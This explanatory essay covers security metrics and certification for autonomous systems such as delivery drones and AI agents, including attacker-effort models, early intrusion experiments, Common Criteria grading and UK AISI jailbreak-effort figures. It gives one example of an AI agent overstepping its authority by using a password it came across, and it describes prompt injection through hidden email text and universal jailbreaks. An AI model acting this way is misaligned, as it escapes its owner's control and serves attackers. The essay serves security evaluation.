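# Security metrics for autonomous systems: certifying that a system is secure and monitoring it in use

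## What a security metric for an autonomous system would have to measure

A security metric is a defined procedure that turns observations of a system into a value for how secure the system is. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (Kunz, Haas and colleagues, 2026) adds that the procedure must be reproducible and that the value indicates only "some aspect" of security. Researchers have proposed hundreds of such metrics for passwords, networks and software, but none has become the recognised measure for an autonomous system such as a self-driving car, a delivery drone or an AI agent.

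A pharmacy chain comparing two delivery drones can find range, payload and price on both data sheets and check each figure. Neither sheet gives a figure for how hard it would be for a stranger to take over the drone in flight or copy customers' addresses from its memory. One supplier may hold a certificate and the other a report from outside testers, but the chain has no common scale for comparing the two documents. Rouff and Watkins, in a monograph on assurance for such systems, note that drones have begun to deliver packages and groceries, but that assuring their safety, privacy and security "is still a huge challenge".

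### The terms

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines an autonomous system as one that makes its own decisions or takes its own actions without human supervision or control. Few products fully meet that definition. For security purposes, a machine or program counts as autonomous if it chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A drone that picks its own route is therefore autonomous even if somebody watches the fleet from a control room. An example in software is an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools. It acts on computers in several steps to complete a task, for example by reading a customer's e-mail, looking up the order and issuing a refund.

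Security is a system's ability to meet its stated requirements while someone is deliberately trying to make it violate them. Safety concerns harm more generally, and most safety methods assume unintentional causes, such as worn bearings, gusts or programming mistakes. In security, an adversary chooses the inputs, which makes the usual statistics less reliable. Ten thousand uneventful flights are fair evidence about the next thousand in similar weather, but poor evidence about what happens when an attacker has spent a month looking for one harmful radio message that never occurred in those flights. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Flammini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes security within the study of dependable systems as the area where failures are mainly caused by people acting maliciously.

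A breach is an event in which the system violates its security requirements. The likelihood of a breach depends on the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about who attacks, why, and with what access, skill and resources. For a drone, the threat model might assume a teenager with a radio transmitter or a state that can bribe the drone's chip supplier. A red team is a group of testers who attack a system with its owner's permission to find out whether they can breach it.

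Assurance means the grounds for confidence that a security claim is true. It is distinct from security itself, since a drone can be secure without anyone having good reason to believe so. A certificate is one form of assurance, in which a recognised body states that a named version of a system met specified requirements on a given date. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds the condition that a tool's certificate covers operation "within designated parameters" and under proper care.

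A security metric for an AI agent has to cover two kinds of breach, because security for an agent includes staying within the authority its owner granted. In the first, a stranger attacks the agent, for instance by prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads, such as a hidden sentence in an email, to make it follow the attacker's instructions. In the second, the agent exceeds its authority with no attacker involved, for example by using a password it came across to get past an obstacle in its task. Counting only repelled attacks would leave out the second kind.

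### Four things to count

Suppose the pharmacy chain decides to produce a figure of its own. There are four different things it could count on the same drone.

It could measure the care that the supplier took in building and checking the drone, such as by the share of the flight-control code that a second engineer reviewed before release. Official evaluations rely heavily on such evidence. *Directions in Security Metrics Research* (Jansen, 2009) reviewed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *Security Metrics*, Radack's summary of that review for NIST, gives the reasoning that a correct and effective product is not possible without a correct and effective development process. Even if that is right, a good process is necessary but not sufficient, so this kind of metric can give a reason to doubt the drone's security but can't show that the finished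 drone has no vulnerabilities.

The metric could count the published flaws in the drone's software for which the supplier has not yet issued a fix, perhaps weighted by severity. This takes little effort, and two people with the same list and weights will get the same number. But the number also depends on how many people have looked for flaws, so a drone that no outside researcher has examined gets zero, the best possible score.

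Resistance to attack costs more to measure. The chain hires a red team, gives it one drone and a threat model (no inside help, two weeks, equipment from ordinary shops), and records the share of attempts in which the team diverts a parcel. The figure comes from real attempts, but it applies only to that team and those two weeks.

Finally, a metric would have to measure how the system behaves in use. Over a year of deliveries, the chain could count the flights in which the drone left its approved route without an instruction, and record how long each departure lasted before the operator knew of it. But operators can count only what they see. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) represents each computer i by a state s_i(t), which is 0 if the computer is secure at time t and 1 if an attacker has compromised it. The defender has only an observation o_i(t), which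 can differ from s_i(t) because of false alarms and missed attacks. If an operator's observations of 200 drones add up to zero, some of the drones may still be compromised.

Trends are also hard to interpret. Radack points out that when antivirus software detects fewer viruses, the software may be becoming less effective, other defences may have improved, or few people may be attacking.

*A Framework for Security Metrics Based on Operational System Attributes*, by Jonsson and Pirzadeh, divides security metrics into protective and behavioural ones. A threat in the environment launches an attack, and if the attack finds a vulnerability, an intrusion results. The intrusion is an error inside the system, which may or may not lead to a failure outside it. Protective metrics concern the system's input and measure how well it keeps attacks out. Behavioural metrics concern its output and measure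 whether it delivers its service to authorised users and refuses it to everybody else. The red team's figure for the drone is protective, and the count of off-route flights is behavioural. The two can point to different conclusions for months, because an intruder who only copies addresses doesn't change any routes. Code reviews and lists of flaws are indirect evidence about the input side.

Behavioural metrics seem more mature than protective ones, though mostly for properties that don't involve an adversary. Availability has a standard formula, the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to repair, so a drone that runs for 396 hours between failures and takes 4 hours to repair is available 99% of the time. Jonsson and Pirzadeh found few proposed metrics for confidentiality and knew of none for exclusivity, their word for denying any unauthorised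 use of a service. They argue that protection depends more on the absence of weak mechanisms than on the presence of strong ones, so the strengths of individual mechanisms can't simply be added up. They conclude that a composite metric is hard to define. Their model also leaves out insider problems, and an AI agent that oversteps its authority looks much more like an insider than an outside attacker.

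### Hundreds of metrics, none for a whole robot

Researchers have proposed hundreds of security metrics. According to Kunz and colleagues, Verendel (2009) examined 90 models and metrics in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, and a later study by Morrison and colleagues collected 346 software security metrics from 63 papers. In *How to Quantify the Security Level of Embedded Systems?*, Longueira-Romero, Iglesias and colleagues (2021) looked for metrics suited to embedded systems, the computers built into machines such as cars and drones. They started with 531 metrics and kept 169 after removing duplicates, metrics without a clear definition, and those specific to organisations or networks. Of the 169, 77.5% concern software alone (such as lines of code or number of functions), and only one (0.6%) concerns hardware alone.

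Measuring the security of every component would not measure the security of the whole system, because two systems that are each considered secure can form an insecure one when connected. Radack states that no metric captures the total state of security of a system. Pendleton and colleagues find that cryptographers have had great success in measuring the security of cryptographic building blocks, but that the measurement of whole systems lags far behind.

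*A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (DiLuoffo and Michalson, 2021) looked for measures covering a robot's overall architecture, hardware, software, learned components and suppliers, and found no set that fully covers any system, let alone an autonomous one. In one of its examples, INTEGRITY, an operating-system kernel from Green Hills, earned a very high grade under the Common Criteria, an international evaluation standard, but the evaluation left out device drivers, applications and hardware.

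DiLuoffo and Michalson then sketch their own score. For each layer of the robot, they multiply a level of assurance by three factors: the attacker's likely reward, the likely damage, and the likelihood that the attacker acts. Each layer has a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means the most trust, and a network of conditional probabilities joins the layers. Taken literally, the formula gives a drone more trust when an attack on it is more likely, unless the assessor scores the three factors in reverse. The survey leaves the definition of the metrics to future research.

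NIST's current guidance, the *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024), has the more modest aim of helping an organisation judge whether its own policies, procedures and controls are adequate. The pharmacy chain could use it for its offices, but would get little help from it in choosing a drone.

### What autonomy changes

Everything so far also applies to an office server, but a drone adds learned components, such as a neural network that recognises landing sites in camera images. Engineers train such a component on examples, without specifying what it should do with every possible image. NIST's review divides security into correctness, meaning that the security mechanisms do precisely what their specification says, and effectiveness, meaning that they withstand attack. Where the specification has gaps, an evaluator has nothing to check correctness against. *Assessing Trustworthiness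 of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) notes that most conventional processes assume requirements are fixed, complete and precise before operation begins. That assumption poorly suits machines that learn from experience or adapt to other machines around them.

An autonomous system's sensors add to what a security metric must measure. The attack surface metric, as Pendleton and colleagues describe it, measures the number and severity of possible attacks through service access points such as network sockets. A drone's camera and satellite receiver are not access points in that sense, but someone with a printed pattern or a radio transmitter may be able to feed them misleading input without breaking into anything.

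A certificate applies to one version of the software, but cars and drones receive updates over the air, which Flammini and colleagues count among the reasons why such systems become more complex and less predictable. On a strict reading, the certificate lapses with the first update, which makes no sense if the update fixes a vulnerability. Kunz and colleagues want to replace audits at a single point in time with automatic checks. They break a written requirement down into a property of some resource, an operator and a target value, so that a program can repeat the check as often as needed. On the drone, for example, the program would check that signature checking for updates equals "on". This detects a setting that somebody switched off, but not an attack for which nobody wrote a requirement. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes instead to revise the permitted pairs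 of use and context as evidence comes in. A drone might first be allowed to carry parcels over farmland in daylight, and later over the city centre.

A drone also has no pilot on board to notice when the navigation display shows a motorway where there is a river, so without an equivalent cross-check it flies on. Chance and colleagues therefore call for both monitoring and certification to continue while the system is in operation. If they are right, the drone's security depends partly on whoever monitors the fleet, and the buyer has to measure the quality of that monitoring as well as the security of the drone itself.

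### Six tests

Longueira-Romero and colleagues report that Savola consulted 141 security experts from 21 countries, arrived at 19 criteria for a good metric, and concluded that no metric could meet them all. A shorter list is enough to compare the measures that suppliers and regulators use.

1. Does the value predict breaches? Drones with a better score should suffer fewer of them when comparable attackers try. Flater (2018), in *Bad security metrics*, calls it generally acknowledged that few metrics predict as well as their uses require. Verendel, who classified work from 1981 to 2008, found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear" for want of comparison with empirical data. Good data would not settle everything either, since, as *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* argues, no observation can show an arbitrary system to be secure.

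2. Would two laboratories get the same value? NIST's review asks that different competent evaluators agree, and that the same team agrees with itself the second time. The figures available in practice, by Radack's account, generally reflect an evaluator's reasoned estimates and may be subjective.

3. For which attacker does it hold? Password researchers handle this well. They count the guesses that a particular cracking program needs, so the attacker is part of the definition, and Pendleton and colleagues warn against relying on one program because others give different results. Buyers differ too in the threats they face and the risks they tolerate. A drone fit to carry pizza may not be fit to carry morphine.

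4. How long does it stay valid? Flater, in slides for NIST, described an assurance case, the structured argument that a system is fit for use, as a fixed expression facing "an evolving, open world". A new attack technique can make a figure obsolete even if nobody touches the drone.

5. Can a supplier raise it without improving security? Anyone can shrink an attack surface by uninstalling security software, which is why Pendleton and colleagues advise caution with that metric. A supplier can also keep its count of known flaws low by discouraging people from looking for them.

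6. Can a user understand it? Julisch (2009), in *A Unifying Theory of Security Metrics with Applications*, complains that the field has no basic unit: some metrics are percentages, others frequencies or sums of money. A sound figure may still mislead, because people do not always handle quantitative information rationally, as Verendel, in *Some Problems in Quantified Security*, notes from earlier experiments. Often the numbers 1, 2 and 3 merely stand for low, medium and high. A buyer who sees a 3 on one drone and a 1 on the other may well conclude that the drone with the 3 is three times as secure, and a ranking supports no such conclusion.

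## Attacker effort as a measure: the attempt to copy reliability engineering

Engineers can usually estimate how often a pump or a program will fail. They run it under conditions close to real use, record the failures, and calculate a failure rate or mean time to failure. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring security in the same way. They objected to the security levels then in use, such as those in the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", because a level reflected only the safeguards the developers had built in and did not measure how the system would behave under attack.

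### Effort in place of time

The proposal replaces the terms of reliability engineering with security equivalents. In reliability, a fault such as a programming error causes a failure only when some input triggers it, and the usage environment determines which inputs the system receives. In security, a vulnerability replaces the fault and a breach replaces the failure. The usage environment covers the population of attackers and their actions, along with normal operation. Littlewood and colleagues include people who attack without using a computer, such as someone who bribes or blackmails an operator.

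Operating time is a poorer measure for security than for reliability. A running program keeps receiving new inputs, so hours of operation are a fair measure of the stress on it. But a drone that nobody attacks can fly for ten years without a breach, and its owner learns nothing about how well it resists attack. Littlewood and colleagues therefore measure effort, which combines the attacker's time, money, experience and ability. The owner can't always see this effort. An attacker may buy the same model of drone and spend months taking it apart at home before going near the pharmacy chain's fleet. Some effort also has no duration, such as a bribe, which succeeds or fails in a moment with a probability that depends on its size.

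Let E be the effort that attackers spend up to the next breach. The security function R(e) is the probability that E is greater than e, meaning that the system survives an effort of e. The mean effort to next breach is the average of E. It is the average effort that many similar attackers would spend if each started from scratch on the same drone and kept going until they succeeded.

Littlewood and colleagues set accidental breaches aside because ordinary reliability methods, with time as the variable, can deal with them. An AI agent that oversteps its authority when nobody is attacking it causes an accidental breach. Attacker effort doesn't measure such breaches, so agents need a separate measure for them.

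### What a test without a breach is worth

The simplest assumption, borrowed from reliability engineering, is that every further hour of attack has the same small chance of success, whatever happened before. E then follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is m, the chance of surviving an effort T is exp(−T/m). A drone with an m of 10 person-weeks has a 90% chance of surviving one person-week of attack, a 37% chance of surviving ten, and a 5% chance of surviving thirty.

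The pharmacy chain doesn't know m. Suppose its red team attacks the drone for 30 person-weeks and never gets in. If m were 10 person-weeks, the chance of failing for that long would be only 5%, and it would be lower still if m were smaller. The chain can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that m is at least about 10 person-weeks (30 divided by the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3). As a rule of thumb, a test without a breach supports a claim that the mean is at least one third of the effort used in the test. The same rule applies to a red team that fails to take over a helicopter with mathematically verified software. To claim an m of 100 person-weeks, the chain would have to pay for 300 person-weeks of attacks without a breach.

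Like any red team's result, even the modest claim holds only for similar attackers.

The chain really wants to know the chance that nobody will breach the drone during its service life. To calculate that, it needs a second model of how much effort attackers will spend over those years. Suppose m is 10 person-weeks and the service life is five years. If attackers spend two person-weeks a year on the drone, its chance of survival is 37%. If they spend ten a year, the chance is 0.7%, although nothing about the drone has changed. Knowing the average effort isn't enough. If the five-year total is equally likely to be 1 or 19 person-weeks, the average is still 10, but the chance of survival is 53% instead of 37%.

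Littlewood and colleagues leave this second model out because data on attackers' effort over time are hard to get, and because they think it more natural to treat security as a property of the system than to average over everything attackers might do. Separating the two models also makes sense for a buyer. A supplier can reasonably take responsibility for m, but the effort a drone attracts depends on what the buyer uses it to carry, such as pizza or morphine.

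### Attackers who learn and share

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that an attacker's chance of success per hour stays constant. A sensible attacker tries her most promising idea first, so after a string of failures her remaining ideas are worse and her chance falls. But she also learns about the system from her failures, which raises her chance. If these effects roughly cancel out, as they might, an exponential distribution would be a tolerable approximation. It also implies that enough effort always leads to a breach, which an attacker may well not believe.

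Attackers' learning matters most when a buyer adds up the work of several attackers. If the chance of success per hour is constant, only the total effort matters, so fifteen teams working two weeks each are equivalent to one attacker working thirty. But if an attacker's chance per hour grows in proportion to the effort she has already spent, fifteen failed two-week attempts support a lower limit of only about 4 person-weeks on the mean effort needed to break in, compared with 10 under the exponential model. At that lower limit, a single attacker who persists for thirty weeks is practically certain to get in. A buyer who tests with many short attempts may therefore learn very little about a patient attacker.

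The fifteen teams may also have repeated one another's work. If they all used the same few known techniques, the last fourteen failures add little evidence beyond the first.

Attackers can also share what they find. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tries passwords from a finite list. Even her failures have some value, because she could sell the list of passwords she has ruled out, and the next attacker would start from there. A successful breach saves later attackers much more effort, since they can often use the same vulnerability with little work. For this reason, the definition of E covers only the first breach through a given vulnerability. In a fleet of 200 identical drones, m describes the effort needed to take over the first drone, and taking over the other 199 may require almost no further effort.

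### Thirteen students in Göteborg

To find out how attackers really behave, Littlewood and colleagues suggested having "tame" attackers try to break into a designated system. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot experiment, which was, as far as the researchers knew, the first of its kind. It began in February 1993 at Chalmers University of Technology in Göteborg. The target was 22 Sun workstations with a shared file server, which other people kept using for their normal work. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students with a particular interest in computers. They had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not to the server.

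The students had to report the time and resources they spent on each attack, what they hoped to gain, and every breach. They were not allowed to collaborate. At first the experimenters set no end date, because a deadline might have changed how the students divided their effort, but they had to announce one when activity declined.

Of the 22 people who came to the briefing, 13 took part. In seven weeks they sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them during the first days. About two thirds of the attack methods were standard. Nine students restarted a workstation in single-user mode, which gave them full control of that machine. Seven of them went on to gain control of the server and with it the whole system. Four of the six students who ran a password-guessing program found passwords. The system's owner noticed almost nothing. His only definite response to an attack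 was to change back the main administrator password after a student had altered it.

The experimenters got many breaches, but they couldn't express the effort behind them as a single figure. One run of the guessing program took about 24 hours on 22 workstations in parallel and revealed seven passwords. That is more than 500 machine-hours but little human work, with software that was free to anyone, and it has no obvious equivalent in hours of a skilled person's time. Other attacks worked only when an unsuspecting user ran a doctored program, so their success depended partly on the user's actions. Evaluators under the Common Criteria settle such questions by convention, with a table of points for attack difficulty. Olovsson and colleagues had no such table, and they doubted that they could quantify differences in experience or ability.

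The reports were also patchy. Some students left out the time spent planning, and many filled in the forms long after the event. They also disagreed about what counted as a breach. One student recorded the restart and the takeover of the server as a single breach, while another recorded them as two.

The students' behaviour was discouraging for the exponential assumption. They rarely tried a method that was new to them, and few tried anything more after one or two breaches. Some stopped because getting in had been so easy. Even if the students had failed more often, their failures would therefore have been weak evidence about a more imaginative attacker. Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues (1994) presented both the proposal and the pilot in *On measurement of operational security*, and still said that the main questions needed empirical investigation.

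In 1997, Jonsson and Olovsson used data from intrusion experiments to divide attacker behaviour into three phases. Attackers first learn, then work through standard attacks, and finally have to invent new ones. In the standard phase, the times between breaches were consistent with an exponential distribution, which supports the reliability model for attackers with a stock of known methods. This doesn't help much with a well-protected drone, where the standard methods have already failed and the buyer has to worry about attackers who invent new ones.

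### A computer network in Toulouse

A group at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, calculated attacker effort from a map of the system's weaknesses, which avoided the need for live attackers. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche applied the method to a network of more than a hundred workstations and about 700 users in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*. Their report covers 13 months, from June 1995 to July 1996. The journal version, published under nearly the same title (Ortalo, 1999), extends the period to nearly two years.

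The map is a privilege graph. Each node is a set of privileges, such as everything a particular user may do, and an arrow from one node to another means that someone with the first set has a way to obtain the second. This may be a flaw, such as a password that appears in a dictionary, or a convenience feature. For example, Unix, the operating system on these machines, lets users name other people who may use their accounts without a password. If Anna names Ben and Ben names Carl, Carl can reach Anna's account through Ben's, even though Anna didn't name him.

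Every night a program that could detect 13 common kinds of weakness searched the file system and drew a new graph, and the study collected 385 of these graphs. A second program calculated the mean effort an ordinary user would need to reach either of two targets, the all-powerful "root" account or the privileges of the system administrators' group. Each arrow had a success rate λ, and the effort needed to follow it was exponentially distributed with mean 1/λ. Ortalo and colleagues used four rates, from 0.1 for the easiest attacks to 0.0001 for the hardest, and admitted that assigning these rates to particular weaknesses was "rather arbitrary".

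If there is only one route to the target, the mean effort is the sum of the means along it. Two easy steps with rates of 0.1 cost 10 + 10 = 20 units. With several routes, the result depends on how the attacker chooses, and the study compared two assumptions:

- An attacker with total memory keeps all earlier options open and can return to them at any point.
- A memoryless attacker considers only the attacks available from the node she has just reached.

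In both cases the easier attacks are the more likely next steps.

Adding a route to the system can change the mean effort in opposite directions for the two attackers. Suppose the new route starts with an easy step (rate 0.1) and continues with a hard one (rate 0.001). For the attacker with total memory, the mean effort falls slightly, from 20 to 19.8 units, because she has gained an option. For the memoryless attacker it rises from 20 to 510, so by this measure the new vulnerability makes the system about 25 times as secure. The mean rises because half the time she takes the new route, gets stuck at the hard step, and does not turn back.

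Something similar happened on the real network in August 1995, when one user's settings gave nearly six hundred other people a means of attack, opening 3,445 new paths to the administrators' group. The memoryless figure rose by 108%, as if security had doubled. The total-memory figure should have fallen, but there were too many paths to calculate it.

Other changes had the expected effect. In October 1995 a user made the file that lists trusted people writable by everyone. The effort to reach root fell by 27% with total memory and by 8% without, then recovered two days later when the user corrected the mistake. The largest fall came in March 1996, when several direct attacks on root became possible for everyone. Both figures fell by 98%.

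| Measure | What happened during the 13 months | Verdict of Ortalo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the easiest path | Changed three times, counting both targets | Too static for monitoring |
| Number of paths | Changed often, sometimes with little effect on the effort needed | Too many alarms, and some important events missed |
| Mean effort, memoryless attacker | Easier to calculate, but sometimes rose when a weakness appeared | Usable if somebody examines every large change |
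| Mean effort, total memory | Fell whenever a single new weakness appeared | The most plausible, but often impossible to calculate |

The list of known weaknesses changed constantly, and the effort values helped an administrator pick out the changes that brought an attacker closer to a target. Ortalo and colleagues wanted to follow one system over time and considered comparisons between independent systems less important. A buyer choosing between two drones needs such a comparison, but the effort values can't provide it because the weights are arbitrary.

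The study also didn't compare its values with real attacks. The researchers thought such attacks were too rare, and they believed a red team would not represent real attackers well enough. Instead, they checked whether each change in the values made sense given the changes to the network. This is evidence that the program worked as its designers intended, but it remained unknown whether a network with twice the mean effort suffers fewer breaches.

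### The critics and a defence

Verendel's survey, *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, found the same gap across the field. It also found that researchers had taken many assumptions from other disciplines, including reliability theory, with little evidence that they hold for systems under attack. A good example is the exponential distribution in the Toulouse model, which Ortalo and colleagues chose because it gave the results properties they considered intuitive.

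Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, explain why this is not good enough. Deduction from axioms is certain but yields no new facts about the world; those come from observation, which is never certain. A mathematical model of a real system is therefore justified only if it predicts accurately, however reasonable its assumptions look. Physicists, for example, calculate the fall of an object as if there were no air, and only measurement shows that this works for a brick but not for a feather. Security researchers find such measurements hard to make, but Herley and van Oorschot don't accept that as an excuse for skipping them.

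In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley had already argued that because no observation can show a system to be secure, nobody can refute the claim that a given countermeasure is necessary. People keep adding countermeasures in response to new attacks, but no observation can justify removing one. The security writer Bruce Schneier mostly agreed, but replied that people can still compare the cost-effectiveness of measures, even if doing so is "more of an art than a science". Herley welcomed this reply and wanted more attention paid to cases where a measure brings no visible improvement.

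A claim about effort avoids part of this problem because a test can count against it, unlike "the drone is secure", which is compatible with any number of quiet years. Suppose a supplier claims that "the mean effort for attackers like our red team is at least 10 person-weeks". If a comparable team got in after two hours, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Assuming 40-hour weeks and a constant chance of success per hour, so quick a breach has a probability of at most 0.5% if the claim is true. However, unless the claim specifies beforehand which attackers count as "like our red team", the supplier can blame any embarrassing breach on a different kind of attacker.

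*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) identifies nine obstacles to making reliable statements about software security. One is that people don't know all the properties a secure system needs until somebody exploits the lack of one. For example, researchers wrote a 200,000-line mathematical proof that the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, kept information confidential under a stated policy. Four years later, Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in a processor's execution time, violated that guarantee because the proof had not covered timing.

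A figure for attacker effort has the same weakness. An attacker would have had to invent the Spectre technique before anyone knew of it, but only had to read about it afterwards. Böhme compares security tools to a fishing net that will always let some fish through. He advises looking for a counterexample, repairing both the system and the method that missed it, and starting again. An effort figure would then need a date and a new test after each round.

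In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, the security practitioner Adam Shostack defended measurement on more modest grounds. He argued that security, like health, has no correct overall number but has many aspects worth measuring. Measures can also be useful without being correct. He suggested testing narrower hypotheses, for example that quantification can make the confidentiality of information "less bad". A commenter pointed out that Verendel had not rejected quantification itself, but had only shown the limits of the work so far. Herley, also in the comments, predicted that a repeat of the survey in 2019 would find many more papers and still no firm conclusion, unless researchers began to ask which experiment would prove them wrong.

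The Toulouse experiment supports Shostack, since administrators could act on the effort values although no one had shown that they were correct. The standard has to be higher for a certificate, because an administrator who reacts to a misleading value wastes an afternoon, but a buyer who relies on one may deploy 200 vulnerable drones.

### Expert hours for AI safeguards

Attacker effort has returned as a measure in tests of AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs red teams that try to get past the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides the safeguards across a range of harmful requests. For requests about biological misuse, the time differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. *Inaugural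 report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government statement, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and safeguards varied between models.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The request was of a different kind from those in the earlier series, so the six-hour figure can't be added to that series.

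These hours are close to what Littlewood and colleagues had in mind, but they count only experts' time and leave out money, computing power and skill. In reliability arithmetic, a single breach after six hours, treated as an observation from an exponential distribution, is compatible at 95% confidence with a mean effort anywhere between 1.6 and about 240 hours. Comparisons between models can be more certain if the gap is wide enough. If two models were equally hard to break and a team measured one breach of each, the second would take at least 40 times as long as the first in only 1 case out of 41, but at least five times as long in 1 case out of 6.

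The figures also cover only the effort of finding an attack for the first time. Someone who repeats an attack on a drone may still need a radio and a position within range. But later attackers can copy and paste a text jailbreak, so the red team's hours are a poor guide to how much effort those attackers need.

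## Common Criteria certificates: a recognised grade and what it leaves out

The Common Criteria are the most widely recognised standard for certifying the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Many government and defence buyers accept only certified products. Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an accredited US laboratory, reviews failed and flawed evaluations in *SoK* and reports that an evaluation takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

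The standard descends from the Orange Book, which the US Defense Department first published in 1983. Each Orange Book level required a product to have specific security features. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK published their own criteria, ITSEC, in 1990. Under ITSEC, the vendor stated which security features the product had, and the level, from E0 to E6, showed only how thoroughly evaluators had checked that statement. In the 1990s, these four countries, the US and Canada merged their criteria so that vendors would need only one evaluation. The resulting Common Criteria kept ITSEC's separation between a product's features and its level.

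### How an evaluation runs

Suppose the supplier of a delivery drone wants a certificate for the drone's radio module.

1. The supplier writes a security target. This document draws a boundary around the part of the product that the laboratory will examine, and lists the security functions the supplier claims for it, for example that the module obeys only commands signed with the right key.
2. If a protection profile exists for this kind of product, the supplier can adopt it. A protection profile is a ready-made set of requirements for a product category.
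3. The supplier selects the assurance requirements. These determine what evidence it must hand over and what the laboratory must check.
4. An accredited laboratory, which according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) is a private company, installs the module by following the supplier's manual. It tests whether the module meets the claims and searches it for vulnerabilities.
5. A national certifying body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. It publishes the security target and a certification report, but the laboratory's detailed report stays confidential.
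6. The other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, more than thirty countries in all, accept the certificate. Since 2014 they have had to do so only up to the second of seven levels, or for jointly developed protection profiles. Some European countries have recognised higher levels among themselves.

The supplier strongly influences the result because it sets the boundary of the evaluation and chooses and pays the laboratory. Microsoft obtained certificates for several versions of Windows under a protection profile which assumed that every other system Windows communicated with was under the same management. An ordinary computer on the internet never met that condition. The drone's supplier could assume that the operator keeps the signing keys safe, and the laboratory would then not examine how anyone might steal them. Patel notes that each assumption may be reasonable,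 but that enough of them leave little of substance in the evaluation.

### What the levels grade

The seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, grade how thoroughly a product is checked. At EAL1, the laboratory can work without the supplier's help. EAL2 requires some design information and the supplier's own test results. At EAL7, the supplier must support its design with extensive mathematical analysis, so in practice only products with a narrow purpose reach that level, such as data diodes, which let data through in only one direction.

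A higher level doesn't mean the product is more secure. Suppose one drone has an EAL5 certificate for the encryption of its radio link, and another has an EAL2 certificate for its radio link, its software updates and its stored customer addresses. The first drone has the higher level, although no evaluator has looked at how it protects customer addresses. Even for two products with the same security target, there is little published evidence that the one with the higher level provides its security functions more reliably.

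The US no longer uses Common Criteria's evaluation assurance levels. Patel explains that under current US rules, every product in a category must meet exactly the requirements in the same protection profile. This makes certificates easier to compare, but a buyer comparing two certified drones learns only that both passed.

Each EAL includes a grade of vulnerability analysis, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, which sets how strong an attacker the product must resist to pass. EAL4, for example, includes AVA_VAN.3. A supplier can also choose a stricter analysis than its EAL requires, as makers of smart card chips often do. For a buyer worried about break-ins, the AVA_VAN grade is more informative than the EAL.

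### Points for an attack

The evaluation manual, Common Criteria (2022), contains the table of points that the Göteborg experimenters lacked. The manual lists five factors that make an attack difficult: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment. The evaluator gives points for each factor, and the total is the attack potential, meaning how capable an attacker has to be to carry out the attack.

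Suppose the supplier has stored the same secret key in the radio module of every drone of this model. An attacker buys two of the drones, opens them and disturbs the radio chip's power supply until she can extract the key. She can then send commands to the pharmacy chain's drones. One evaluator thinks a proficient person could do this, and another thinks it takes an expert.

| Factor | What the attack requires | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
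|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient person or expert | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| Access | Less than a day, fewer than ten drones | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised, such as tools for analysing power use | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 12 | 15 |

The manual sorts the totals into five bands:

- 0 to 9 points: Basic
- 10 to 13 points: Enhanced-Basic
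- 14 to 19 points: Moderate
- 20 to 24 points: High
- 25 points or more: Beyond High

To pass AVA_VAN.3, a product must resist attackers with up to Enhanced-Basic attack potential. If the attack scores 12 points, these attackers can carry it out and the radio module fails. If it scores 15, it requires at least Moderate attack potential, so the module passes and the attack counts as a residual vulnerability. The two evaluators agree on every fact about the drone and differ on only one of the five factors.

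The disputed judgement is also hard to settle. The manual describes a proficient person as familiar with the security behaviour of this type of product, and an expert as someone who also knows the underlying hardware and the techniques for devising new attacks. Somebody who has disturbed a few chips at home by following instructions from the internet falls between the two. The judgement can also change over time because, according to the manual, free attack tools reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

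The points have no empirical basis. The Common Criteria evaluation manual describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and notes that they may need adjusting to the technology. In the table, the step from a proficient person to an expert is worth 3 points, the same as the step from one month of work to two, but nobody has shown that an expert saves an attacker a month.

The manual's example is a code of four to six digits. In the worst case, users choose four different digits, which gives 5,040 possible codes, or 5,026 without simple rising and falling sequences. At 60 guesses an hour, an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. The attack scores 1 point, which is classed as below Basic in the example, although Basic starts at 0 in the table of bands. This discrepancy in the 2022 edition does not affect the verdict, because a product that can be attacked this easily fails at every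 grade.

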